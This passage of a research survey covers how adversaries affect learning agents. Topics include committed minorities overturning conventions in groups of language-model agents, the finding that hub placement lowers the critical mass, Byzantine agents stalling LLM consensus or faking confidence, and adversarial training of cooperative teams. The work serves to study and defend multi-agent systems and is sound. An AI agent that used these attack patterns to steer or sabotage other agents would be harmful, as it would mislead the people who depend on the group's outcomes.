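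Montanari and Saberi show that the speed of selection depends on how the network is connected, not just on how many neighbours each agent has. They study log-linear learning as mistakes become rare. On any network that fits into a low-dimensional space with only short links, the barrier stays bounded however large the group is. On random networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours, d, the barrier grows in proportion to the size of the group unless x is much better than y. Selection can therefore be exponentially slower on a random network than on a grid, even if every agent has four neighbours in both.

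The grid shows how a bounded barrier arises. When α = 0.3, an agent with two of its four neighbours on x gets 2.6 from x and 2 from y, so it switches to x. An agent with only one neighbour on x would lose 1.7 by switching. Suppose x has taken over a rectangle of agents.

1. The first agent to join along one side of the rectangle does so by mistake and loses 1.7.
2. The others along that side now have two neighbours on x, and each gains 0.6 by joining.
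3. If the side is four agents long, these three gains add up to 1.8, so the new row raises the potential overall. Shorter rows lower it.

The group therefore has to grow into a rectangle of about three by four agents, which is unlikely, but after that x spreads. The barrier is 10.6 on a large grid, whether the grid has a thousand agents or a million.

In a random network, an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other, so a growing cluster of x agents keeps gaining links to y agents. In the coordination game here, Montanari and Saberi's condition for x to spread slowly on a random network is α < d − 2, or a payoff gain below 2 when each agent has four neighbours. Above 2, a single neighbour on x is enough to make an agent switch, and x spreads quickly on any network with at most four neighbours per agent.

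Adding long-range links to a grid can also slow selection. If the probability of a link falls off slowly enough with distance, the barrier again grows in proportion to the size of the group. If it falls off faster, x spreads through most of the network but not into small, densely connected pockets.

Kreindler and Young (2012) conclude in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* that x can spread quickly on every network without isolated agents. In their model, payoffs are averages over neighbours, and the initial error rate is the probability that an agent chooses x when all its neighbours play y. If this rate is at least 5% and α is above 0.83, the expected number of revisions per agent before x has a majority is bounded for all such networks. With a gain of 1.5, the bound is below 80.

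Their argument tracks the overall share of x rather than its spread through the network. When every agent has the same number of neighbours, the share of x among an agent's neighbours, averaged over all agents, equals the share in the whole group. If the noise and the gain are large enough, then however the adopters are arranged, the average probability of choosing x exceeds its current share as long as x is in the minority, so the share rises on average at every step. For networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, they weight each adopter by its number of links.

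The results are consistent because they assume different noise levels. Montanari and Saberi fix the payoff gain and let mistakes become vanishingly rare, while Kreindler and Young keep mistakes common. For a gain of 0.3, Kreindler and Young's condition requires an initial error rate of about 10%, far above the 1.8% on the ring at β = 2. The higher error rate speeds up selection but leaves more agents off x. At 10%, a large complete network settles with only about 92% of its agents on x. Kreindler and Young also acknowledge that random networks are exponentially slow at smaller gains, and that clustered networks can be much faster than their bound. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues later extended the bound to directed networks, where influence may run only one way.

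Selection is fast on clustered networks because small groups of agents playing x can form and spread in many places independently. A large ring even needs fewer revisions per agent than a small one. At β = 5 and α = 0.3, agents on a ring of ten revise about 3,900 times each before they all play x. On a ring of a million, such groups form all along the ring and spread towards one another, so half the agents play x after about 200 revisions each.

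### Two rules with the same long-run outcome

The learning rule also affects how play reaches the stochastically stable outcomes, even when it doesn't change those outcomes. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, compare log-linear learning with Metropolis learning. In Metropolis learning, an agent draws one option at random and switches if it is no worse than its current option. If it is worse by L, the agent switches with probability exp(−βL). Both rules have the same stationary distribution in potential games, so their stochastically stable outcomes are also the same.

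In one simulation, 15 sensors chose how far to sense, with wider coverage using more energy. In 20 short runs with very little noise, log-linear learning took 43 steps on average to reach an equilibrium and Metropolis learning took 64. The two methods' equilibria were about equally good, averaging 230 out of a possible 247. Metropolis learning found the best equilibrium three times and log-linear learning once, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

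In a longer run at the same noise level, neither rule reached the best outcome in a million steps. Log-linear learning stayed at one equilibrium throughout, and Metropolis learning moved once. With about ten times as much noise, both reached the best outcome quickly, but Metropolis learning repeatedly left it for long periods, while log-linear learning returned at once.

Jaleel and Shamma prove more generally that if a set of states traps the group for a while under both rules, leaving it is never harder under Metropolis learning than under log-linear learning. Suppose an agent's current option earns 4, its best option earns 5 and a third earns 3.5. Moving to the third option has a resistance of 0.5 under Metropolis learning, which compares it with the current option, and 1.5 under log-linear learning, which compares it with the best. An agent with only two options faces the same resistance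 under either rule, so on the ring the two rules' speeds differ only by constant factors.

### How soon an adversary reaches the worse convention

Brown and colleagues based their warning about short-run behaviour on simulations of a ring of ten agents at β = 2. They measured how long each of their three types of adversary took to first move the ring from all-x to all-y, with one to nine false neighbours and payoff gains from 0.2 to 0.6.

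A rough calculation for α = 0.3, which assumes that y spreads as a single stretch, shows why stochastic stability predicts these times poorly.

| False neighbours | Selected by noise | Average revisions to first reach all-y |
|---|---|---|
| None | All-x | 67,000 |
| One, fixed victim | All-x | 13,000 |
| One, random victims | All-y | 13,000 |
| One, reactive | All-y | 2,100 |
| Three, reactive | All-y | 230 |

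Noise takes about as long to select an outcome against the fixed adversary as against the random one, although the outcomes are opposite. The random adversary's long-run advantage depends on a much higher precision than this.

In the simulations too, the fixed and random types were hard to tell apart at low payoff gains. With one false neighbour and a gain of at least 0.4, the fixed adversary took at least twice as long as the random one. With few false neighbours and a large gain, the reactive adversary was at least ten times faster than the other two. It also improved sharply from two false neighbours to three, which does match the thresholds. With nine false neighbours, all three types took nearly the same time.

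A first visit to all-y may also be brief. With one random false neighbour, the ring returns to all-x in about 400 revisions, so at this precision it spends little time at all-y. The first-arrival time is therefore misleading when only the average payoff matters, though it is the right measure if a single visit does lasting damage.

### Fast recovery and fast takeover

A designer wants the group to leave all-y quickly and all-x slowly, but several features that speed up one exit also speed up the other, noise most clearly. On the ring of ten, reducing noise by raising β from 2 to 5 increases the time three reactive false neighbours take to move the group out of all-x from about 230 revisions to about 15,000. It also increases the time the group takes to recover from all-y without an adversary, from a few hundred revisions to 39,000.

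Choosing a network involves a similar trade-off. On the ring, mistakes spread easily because each agent has only two neighbours, and an adversary can exploit this. On the complete network with summed payoffs, even an adversary that attaches a false neighbour to every agent faces a barrier of 30.5 to move the group from all-x to all-y. But a group that starts at all-y must cross a barrier of 22.2 to leave. The complete network therefore suits a designer who can start every agent on x and is sure that x will remain the better option. If conditions change, it could keep the group on an outdated convention for as long as the group operates.

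A larger payoff gain makes all-y slower to reach and easier to leave. In Brown and colleagues' simulations with one random false neighbour, the agents took nearly a hundred times as long to reach all-y at a gain of 0.6 as at 0.4. On the complete network of ten agents, raising the gain from 0.3 to 1 lowers the barrier out of all-y from 22.2 to 18.

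## How large a committed minority overturns a convention among language-model agents?

The thresholds for log-linear learners can be derived from the known rule by which they choose actions. Nobody has written down such a rule for language models, so researchers run experiments to measure how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention in a group of language models. Most of these experiments use the naming game, a coordination game in which agents try to agree on a word.

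### The naming game and critical mass

At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. In the version for language models, both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Agents remember only their own last few interactions. Every word is worth the same, so the payoff gain is zero, and log-linear learners would spend equal time on each word in the long run.

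Researchers measure the critical mass by starting with a group whose members remember only the old word. They commit some agents to a new word and look for the smallest committed share that leads everyone else to switch.

A simple rule shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used.

1. If 10% of agents are committed, an ordinary agent hears the new word from most of its last five partners less than 1% of the time. The new word's share of all choices rises from 10% to 11% and stays there.
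2. If 20% are committed, this happens 6% of the time. The share rises to 25%, which makes such majorities more common, so it rises to 28%, then 31%, and eventually 100%.

The critical mass under this rule is about 17%. If agents instead base their choice on their last eleven partners, it is about 24%, because the new word is less likely to gain a majority by chance in a longer memory.

A committed minority too small to overturn the convention still does harm. With 10% committed, ordinary agents fail to match in 12% of their interactions and average 82 points instead of 100. With 20% committed, ordinary agents earn 100 again once they have all switched to the adversary's chosen word.

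Theorists usually study the minimal naming game, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says one word from its list. If the listener knows the word, both delete all their other words; otherwise the listener adds it. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts the critical mass in this game at about 10%. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites a range of 10% to 40% across theoretical models and 25% in an experiment with human groups.

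### Strong and weak conventions

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with groups of 24 agents. All agents in a group were copies of the same language model, and each had a memory of five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group. With ten letters to choose from, the groups agreed on one letter within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each for three of the four models tested. The fourth model, Llama 2, took longer.

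They tested committed minorities with only two letters, Q and M.

| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

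Individual agents had no clear preference between the letters M and Q. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experience. After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeats a letter that matched and otherwise switches to its partner's letter, about equally for both letters. After two mismatches, it favors M. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, M accounts for about 56% of choices. Agents that choose M are then more likely to match and so to repeat it, which increases M's share further.

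The strong convention took more committed agents to overturn than the weak one in three of the four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its 26 to 14 split in favour of M could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

The range from 2% to 67% partly reflects differences in the tests. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, and Flint Ashery and colleagues ran each of those tests only three times, compared with ten for the other models. In a group of 24, each agent is about 4% of the total, so the minority's share can change only in steps of that size.

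### How interaction changes a preference

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, therefore recorded each model's behaviour in advance. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. For each history, they took the scores that the model assigned to the two words and chose a word with probability

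exp(score/T) / [sum of exp(score/T) over both words],

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. This is the formula for log-linear learning, with the model's scores in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of the precision β. Their temperature of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2. The scores depend on the agent's whole recent history, however, so the potential function does not give the group's long-run behaviour.

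The experiments tested four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) on eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Interaction between agents could strengthen a preference, reverse it, or create one among neutral agents. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group's choice also varied between models. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

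Larger groups were more predictable. In small groups, chance early on can establish either word, but its effect shrinks as the group grows. Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the strong word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Flint and colleagues also calculated what happens in a very large group when a few agents stray from an established convention. For most models and word pairs, either both conventions recover or only the strong one does. When the weak one does not recover, stray choices multiply until the group abandons it, which explains how a convention can collapse without an adversary.

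Agreement on either word is an equilibrium of the naming game, since an agent that switched alone would lose points. Some language-model agents leave such an equilibrium anyway, which game theory alone would not predict. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young" never settle on either word and keep mismatching, so their efficiency stays below what they would get by all using the same word.

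### Committed agents at the hubs

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues used the recorded behaviour of the same four models to simulate agents on networks, where agents interact only with their neighbours. To test committed minorities, they ran 200 simulations of 10,000 agents for each share of committed agents. They defined the critical mass as the smallest share at which at least half of the simulated groups switched conventions.

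On the most uneven network, agents have 8.6 links on average, but a few hubs have up to 100. The committed agents occupied the best-connected, random or least-connected positions.

| Position of committed agents | Median critical mass, most uneven network | Median critical mass, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected | 35% | 15% |

These medians cover all four models, all eleven word pairs and both directions of change. The minority needed to overturn a convention was never larger at hubs than at random positions, and never larger at random positions than at the least-connected ones.

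The differences between positions almost disappear if one counts interactions instead of agents. The best-connected 2.5% of agents on the uneven network have about 55 links each, so they make up about 16% of all link ends and are an ordinary agent's partner about 16% of the time. The least-connected 35% have four or five links each, which also comes to about 16% of link ends. On the more even network, all three medians correspond to roughly 13%. A typical group thus seems to switch when committed agents make up a certain share of its members' partners, wherever those agents are in the network. If so, a designer could remove most of the advantage of attacking from hubs by limiting how many interactions each agent has.

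The medians hide large differences between models. The next table gives the median critical mass for committed agents in random positions.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Four neighbours each | Most uneven network | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| | Weak | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| | Weak | 5% | 9% | 10% |
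| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| | Weak | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| | Weak | 10% | 19% | 26% |

Conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents are easier to overturn on sparse networks than in a group where every agent can meet every other. The same is true of QwQ's weak conventions, but its strong conventions show no clear trend. Llama's strong conventions are hardest to overturn on the sparsest network, while its weak ones are extremely fragile on every network. On the two uneven networks, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn six of the nine conventions that Passaro and colleagues could compare.

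At the other extreme, some conventions were overturned only when at least 95% of agents were committed. Nearly all of these cases involved QwQ, and the usual figure was 99.2%. The ordinary agents may never have switched. If 99.2% of agents are committed and the rest keep the old word, about 98.4% of interactions match, which is above the 98% threshold for consensus in the simulations of convention formation.

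The network linking agents can change which convention is stronger. When all agents are linked to each other, large groups of GPT-4o agents always settle on "she" over "he". When each agent had four neighbours, they settled on "he" in 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. A test in which all agents can interact may therefore misidentify the vulnerable convention.

### What a critical mass does and does not guarantee

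Hub placement approximates the worst-case attack, whereas random placement represents an average one. But hubs were only the worst of the three placements tested, and the networks were random, without separate communities. In real social networks, communities can keep using different words for a long time. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) found that a few committed agents could break such a deadlock, whether they were chosen for having many links, for lying on many of the shortest paths between other agents, or for being close to the main cluster that already used their word.

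Committed agents are also a weak kind of adversary, because they never adapt. Passaro and colleagues point out that a longer list of words lets a group move between conventions indirectly, which can make an attack easier or harder. For example, if a third word is easy to establish and easy to replace, an adaptive adversary might move the group to that word first and then to the one it wants.

Even for the placements tested, nearly half of the groups may still switch when the committed minority is just below the critical mass, so the critical mass is not a safe limit. A designer who could accept only a 1% chance of losing the convention would need a lower threshold.

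The critical mass also depends on how long the experimenter waits. Flint Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 rounds for most models, whereas the simulations by Passaro and colleagues could last up to 100,000. In the minimal naming game, if all committed agents use the new word, agreement on that word is the only state the group can never leave, so even one committed agent eventually wins. But *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) reports that below the critical mass the wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so the 10% threshold separates fast change from extremely slow change.

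Committed agents can overturn a convention much faster if they move around. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents that adopt the majority choice among their neighbours, along with committed agents that sometimes swap places with a neighbour. In many of their set-ups, the minority always converted everyone if the simulation ran long enough, so they measured how long it took.

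A stochastic-stability analysis of language models would lower the temperature towards zero, whereas the simulations keep it at 0.5 and stop after a fixed number of rounds. The simulation results may be more useful than such an analysis to someone running a group of agents at that temperature, but they do not show which convention would prevail in the long run as noise approaches zero.

In 15 of the 704 combinations of model, convention, network and placement that Passaro and colleagues tested, the convention collapsed under the agents' ordinary behaviour, with no committed agents present. All 15 involve two conventions among Llama agents, "her" and "short". Passaro and colleagues exclude these cases from their comparison of models because there was no lasting convention for an adversary to attack. "Her" did hold without committed agents when every agent was linked to every other, so testing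 only that network would have missed its instability on others.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Language models learn from text that includes research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing known results instead of forming their own conventions. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a word after a match, but fewer predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

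They also object that the simulation code makes an agent narrow its list to the last word that matched, which would make agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this is a standard part of the naming game and explains only how a pair agrees. Different pairs first agree on different words, and the group must still reach a single one. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues are stronger evidence against the objection, because their agents have only a record of their last five interactions, with no list to narrow, and their groups still nearly always converge.

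To address the main objection, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believed this and followed the recommended strategy would stay with its first successful word, which would keep a large group divided. A memorised rule of keeping the winning word also would not explain why groups switch to a committed minority's word, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q unprompted.

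The reply makes it unlikely that the models were acting out a known group result, but their habits, such as repeating a word that worked, could still come from training text. The origin of those habits makes little difference to the critical mass in this game, because an adversary can exploit them either way. It matters more for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, where the same habits may not appear.

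Some evidence comes from outside the naming game. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) traces names that agents coined in about 2.6 million messages across simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Few of these names became shared. In follow-up experiments, agents made up labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate groups settled on different labels, which is hard to explain if the agents were all recalling the same answer.

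The measured thresholds may be out of date, because the tests of committed minorities used models from 2023 to early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers some newer models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents that hold one of two opinions. The chance that an agent adopts an opinion rises with the opinion's support in the group, along the same S-shaped curve as in log-linear learning. In larger groups, the majority influenced agents as strongly or slightly more strongly, while the agents' own bias tended to be weaker. Larger groups may therefore be at least as likely to get stuck on an opinion that their members would not choose alone.

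## How much worse are deliberate adversaries than random faults in trained teams?

When agents follow a fixed learning rule, a committed agent does far more harm than one that makes random errors. The same gap appears in teams of agents trained to cooperate. The size of the gap depends on how the other agents learned to respond to the faulty one.

### How joint training makes agents depend on one another

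In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn more reward. The members of a cooperative team all receive the same reward. Designers usually train a team in a simulator where the algorithm has full information, but each agent later acts only on its own observations. In one common method, value decomposition, each agent learns a score for every action, and the algorithm adjusts the scores until their sum across agents predicts the team's future reward. The total score is highest when every agent picks its own highest-scoring action.

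These scores reflect how teammates behaved in training. If a teammate always came to help lift a heavy object, lifting gets a high score, and the agent keeps trying to lift even when no help comes. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when coordination partly fails, agents face situations they rarely met in training. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) adds that cooperative partners avoid each other's weaknesses because exposing them would lower the shared reward, while an opponent in a competitive game would seek them out.

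Losing a teammate by chance can be enough to make such a team fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), teams of five drones collected data while each drone could fail at any step. As failures became more likely, the success rate fell sharply for drones trained in teams of a fixed size but stayed high for drones trained in teams of varying size.

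Some teams fail even when no agent is faulty, so measuring the harm from a fault requires a fault-free baseline. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such failures by comparing the agents' forecasts of total reward. Agents that share a reward should forecast about the same total from the same starting position, so if one forecasts 100 and another 20, at least one is wrong. In most of the configurations tested, starting positions where the forecasts differed widely led to more low-scoring episodes than positions found by random sampling or a genetic search.

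### What each training objective protects against

Suppose two robots clear boxes for ten rounds. In each round, each robot goes to a heavy box, takes a light box or does nothing. The team earns 10 if both lift the heavy box and 3 for each light box, but a robot alone at the heavy box earns nothing. The table gives the team's average total.

| Rule the honest robot follows | Partner follows the same rule | Partner acts at random | Partner does its worst |
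|---|---|---|---|
| Always heavy | 100 | 43 | 0 |
| Always light | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Heavy until the partner first fails to help, then light | 100 | 40 | 27 |

If the designer trains the robots only against random faults, they stay with the heavy box, because it earns them 43 under those faults, compared with 40 for the light boxes. But they earn nothing against a deliberate adversary. Training them always to expect the worst moves them to the light boxes, which reduces their earnings by 40% when neither robot is faulty.

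M3DDPG (Shihui Li and colleagues, 2019) takes this caution to an extreme by training each agent as if all its teammates were working against it. Phan, Belzner and colleagues found in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (2021) that M3DDPG performed worst in all four of their settings, even when adversaries were present. An agent that can barely succeed alone earns too little reward in such training to learn from.

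Phan and colleagues' method, RADAR, randomly chooses what share of the team is adversarial in each phase of training, from none to nearly all. Each agent has one version that works for the team and one that works against it, and the algorithm improves the two in turn. This trains the team for average performance across many shares of adversaries. They tested RADAR on a predator-prey game and a simulated factory, with 4 to 16 agents. When half of the team were unfamiliar but cooperative partners, RADAR did slightly worse than ordinary training in three settings and better in the fourth. Its worst-case score was clearly the highest in three settings and similar to ordinary training's in the other.

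The third rule in the table costs nothing when both robots are honest, because it reacts to evidence. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, apply this idea to teams in which one unknown member may be Byzantine for a whole episode. Each agent estimates from its own history how likely each teammate is to be the adversary. It then chooses the policy that maximises

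sum over cases θ of P(θ | history) × [lowest expected team reward any adversary can cause in case θ],

where each case θ specifies which agent, if any, is Byzantine. Earlier methods used fixed probabilities in place of P(θ | history), so they had to settle on one compromise for all cases. If one robot in the example is adversarial with probability 20%, "always heavy" earns 80 on average and "always light" earns 54, while the rule that reacts to evidence earns about 85.

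Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, once enough evidence has accumulated, agents that use it do at least as well against the worst adversary as agents that ignore it. The proof assumes that agents update their estimates exactly, but the trained agents approximate them with a neural network. In the experiments, agents trained with this method cooperated about as well as ordinarily trained agents when none were adversarial.

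A designer can also limit the adversary. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a program called the Switcher chooses which agent fails and when during training. The failed agent then acts either at random or as harmfully as possible. The Switcher is trained to minimise the team's reward but receives a penalty c for every fault, so it learns to cause faults only where they do the most damage. In a simulated road network, it concentrated on intersections and on entry and exit points. If c is close to zero, faults can occur anywhere and the agents become very cautious. A high c makes faults rare, which gives the agents less practice with them. Mguni and colleagues prove that training converges when scores are stored in a table or approximated linearly, but the proof does not cover the neural networks used in their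 experiments.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that full adversarial training in cooperative tasks is also often unstable and produces overcautious agents. *Rational Policy Gradient* explains that a partner rewarded for the team's failure sabotages the task, so the other agent learns little. The paper therefore allows only adversaries whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible partner. In the box example, this rules out the idle partner, because doing nothing is never a best response. "Always heavy" then guarantees 3 per round, as much as "always light", so the robots have less reason to give up on the heavy box. However, they never practise against a partner whose goal is to make the team fail.

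### Random and worst-case faults on the same tasks

Mguni and colleagues compared teams with and without the Switcher on tasks where agents malfunctioned during testing. The table gives the average reward for teams trained with QMIX, a value decomposition method. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Agents | Chance of a fault per step | Ordinary training | Training with the Switcher |
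|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering food | 4 | 20% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Chasing a target | 4 | 10% | 395 | 480 |
| StarCraft battle | 3 | 20% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| StarCraft battle | 8 | 20% | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The reward more than doubled in the three-agent battle but rose by only 9% in the eight-agent one. A single fault disables a third of the smaller team, so preparing for it matters more there. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the runs for food gathering without the Switcher varied widely. Even the better teams did badly on the usual StarCraft scale, which has a maximum of 20.

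These gains measure how much the training helps, not how much worse deliberate faults are than random ones. Mguni and colleagues compared the two kinds of fault more directly by replacing the Switcher's decisions with random ones. On the chasing task, teams trained with randomly timed faults did much worse than teams trained with faults chosen by the Switcher.

Li, Guo and colleagues tested the same trained teams with a teammate that acted randomly and with one that had learned to do as much harm as possible. They also tested noisy observations and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all these threats, their method scored about 6% higher than the alternatives in a simple matrix game and in food gathering, and 25% higher in StarCraft.

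In the StarCraft task, four agents fight three opponents, so if one agent contributes nothing, the rest still face an even fight. But in one team trained by an ordinary method, an adversary walked away and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one alone against three opponents. A randomly moving agent is unlikely to keep going in one direction long enough to do this.

However, some of the harm from an adversary comes from the loss of an ally rather than from the adversary's influence. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack study for not separating the two, and reports that even one randomly acting agent can severely raise a team's failure rate. In the box example, "Always heavy" earns 43 with a random partner but nothing with either a deliberate adversary or a partner that has broken down and stopped,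 so the adversary does no more harm there than a missing partner would. An experiment to measure the effect of intent should therefore include a missing agent as well as a random one.

In the largest comparison, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed either the agents' actions or their observations, whether at random, by choosing the most harmful change at each moment, or with an adversary that had learned to plan ahead. They also varied physical conditions such as mass. Teams that cooperated better also withstood mild disturbances better, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

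Robustness also transferred poorly between types of fault. A team's resistance to one kind of action fault predicted its resistance to other action faults better than its resistance to false observations. Resistance to small faults in every agent did not reliably predict resistance to a large fault in one agent. Where a fault occurs therefore matters, as well as whether it is deliberate. The MADDPG algorithm withstood action faults better than the other two algorithms, which Li, Mao and colleagues attribute partly to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training.

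Extra agents do not always help. In Phan and colleagues' factory, conventionally trained teams of 16 scored especially poorly in the worst case compared with teams of four. The number of adversaries in their tests grew with the team, up to three-quarters of its members, whereas in the StarCraft comparison by Mguni and colleagues at most one agent failed at a time. A larger team has more spare capacity when the number of faults is fixed, but may not when faults grow in proportion to team size.

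### Language-model teams that must agree

Teams of language models are usually given instructions rather than trained together, so their members have no shared habits. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether such teams could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no number worth more than another. Each agent starts with a random number. In every round, it sends all the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if all the honest ones end with the same number and one of them started with it.

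Without any Byzantine agents, the teams succeeded in only 42% of runs.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 16% |
| Larger model (Qwen3-14B) | 67% |
| Larger model, told that Byzantine agents may be present | 59% |
| Larger model, no mention of Byzantine agents | 75% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 47% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33% |

The task would be easy for a fixed program. Every agent sees the same list of proposals, so they would agree at once if all of them adopted the lowest number in the first round. The task is difficult for the agents because the highest number would work just as well, so they face a coordination game with many equally good equilibria and have no rule for choosing one.

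The warning about Byzantine agents lowered agreement by 16 percentage points even though no such agents were present. Cautious training similarly makes a team perform worse when there is no adversary.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones that used the larger model. Even one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. An adversary that only wants to prevent agreement succeeds when time runs out.

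The voting rule explains some of this. With one Byzantine agent, the game needs six votes to stop, so two of the eight honest agents can hesitate. With three or four, it needs eight, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going if the Byzantine agents refuse to vote for stopping.

The two models are small, and much more capable ones now exist, so the success rates may be out of date. The adversaries were also weaker than they could have been. They used only one strategy and, unlike the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem, had to send everyone the same message.

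### Why other studies report high tolerance

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng et al., 2025) is more optimistic, reporting that groups of language models can tolerate a high share of faulty agents if the group gives more weight to confident answers. The agents in that study answer questions that have correct answers, so an honest agent can check a claim for itself, whereas in the number game it cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one.

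The studies also assume different adversaries. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that Zheng and colleagues' method relies on each agent's own report of its confidence, and so assumes that Byzantine agents report theirs honestly. If a group of seven adopts its most confident answer, for example, one honest expert can outweigh six faulty agents that report low confidence, but a single faulty agent can also defeat six honest ones by falsely claiming certainty. In the 2026 paper's method, the agent that receives an answer judges how far to trust it.

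Success also means different things in the two settings. A group that answers questions succeeds if its final answer is correct, even if some members still disagree, but a run of the number game fails if even one honest agent holds out.

Some methods rely on a fixed rule with a guarantee instead of trusting the models. The simplest version assumes that at most B agents are Byzantine. Each agent discards the B highest and B lowest numbers it sees and averages the rest. If the honest agents propose 10, 20 and 30 and one liar proposes 50, they drop 10 and 50 and agree on 25. Whatever the liar proposes, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. But the average may not be any agent's starting number, as here, so this result would not count as a success in Berdoz and colleagues' game.

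*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) adds filters of this kind to language-model agents. Prompted agents often failed to agree even when more than two-thirds of them were honest, which is enough for agreement in the Byzantine generals problem. The filters restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from every other, and improved it on sparser networks whose links met a certain condition.

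The condition is roughly that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains a member with enough links to agents outside it. The ring of ten agents does not meet this condition. Suppose five adjacent agents hold 10 and the other five hold 30. Each agent at a border has one neighbour with the other number. If every agent guards against one liar by discarding the highest number above its own and the lowest number below it, the border agents ignore that neighbour and never change their numbers, so the ring stays divided even if every agent is honest.

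### Why testing does not establish a worst case

The harm from a tested adversary is a lower bound on the harm from the worst one. If a team keeps 90% of its reward against the strongest adversary trained so far, its worst case is 90% or less. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that a most harmful adversary exists for any fixed team. To the adversary, the trained agents are part of the environment, so finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But a learning algorithm may stop at an attack that is good but not the most harmful.

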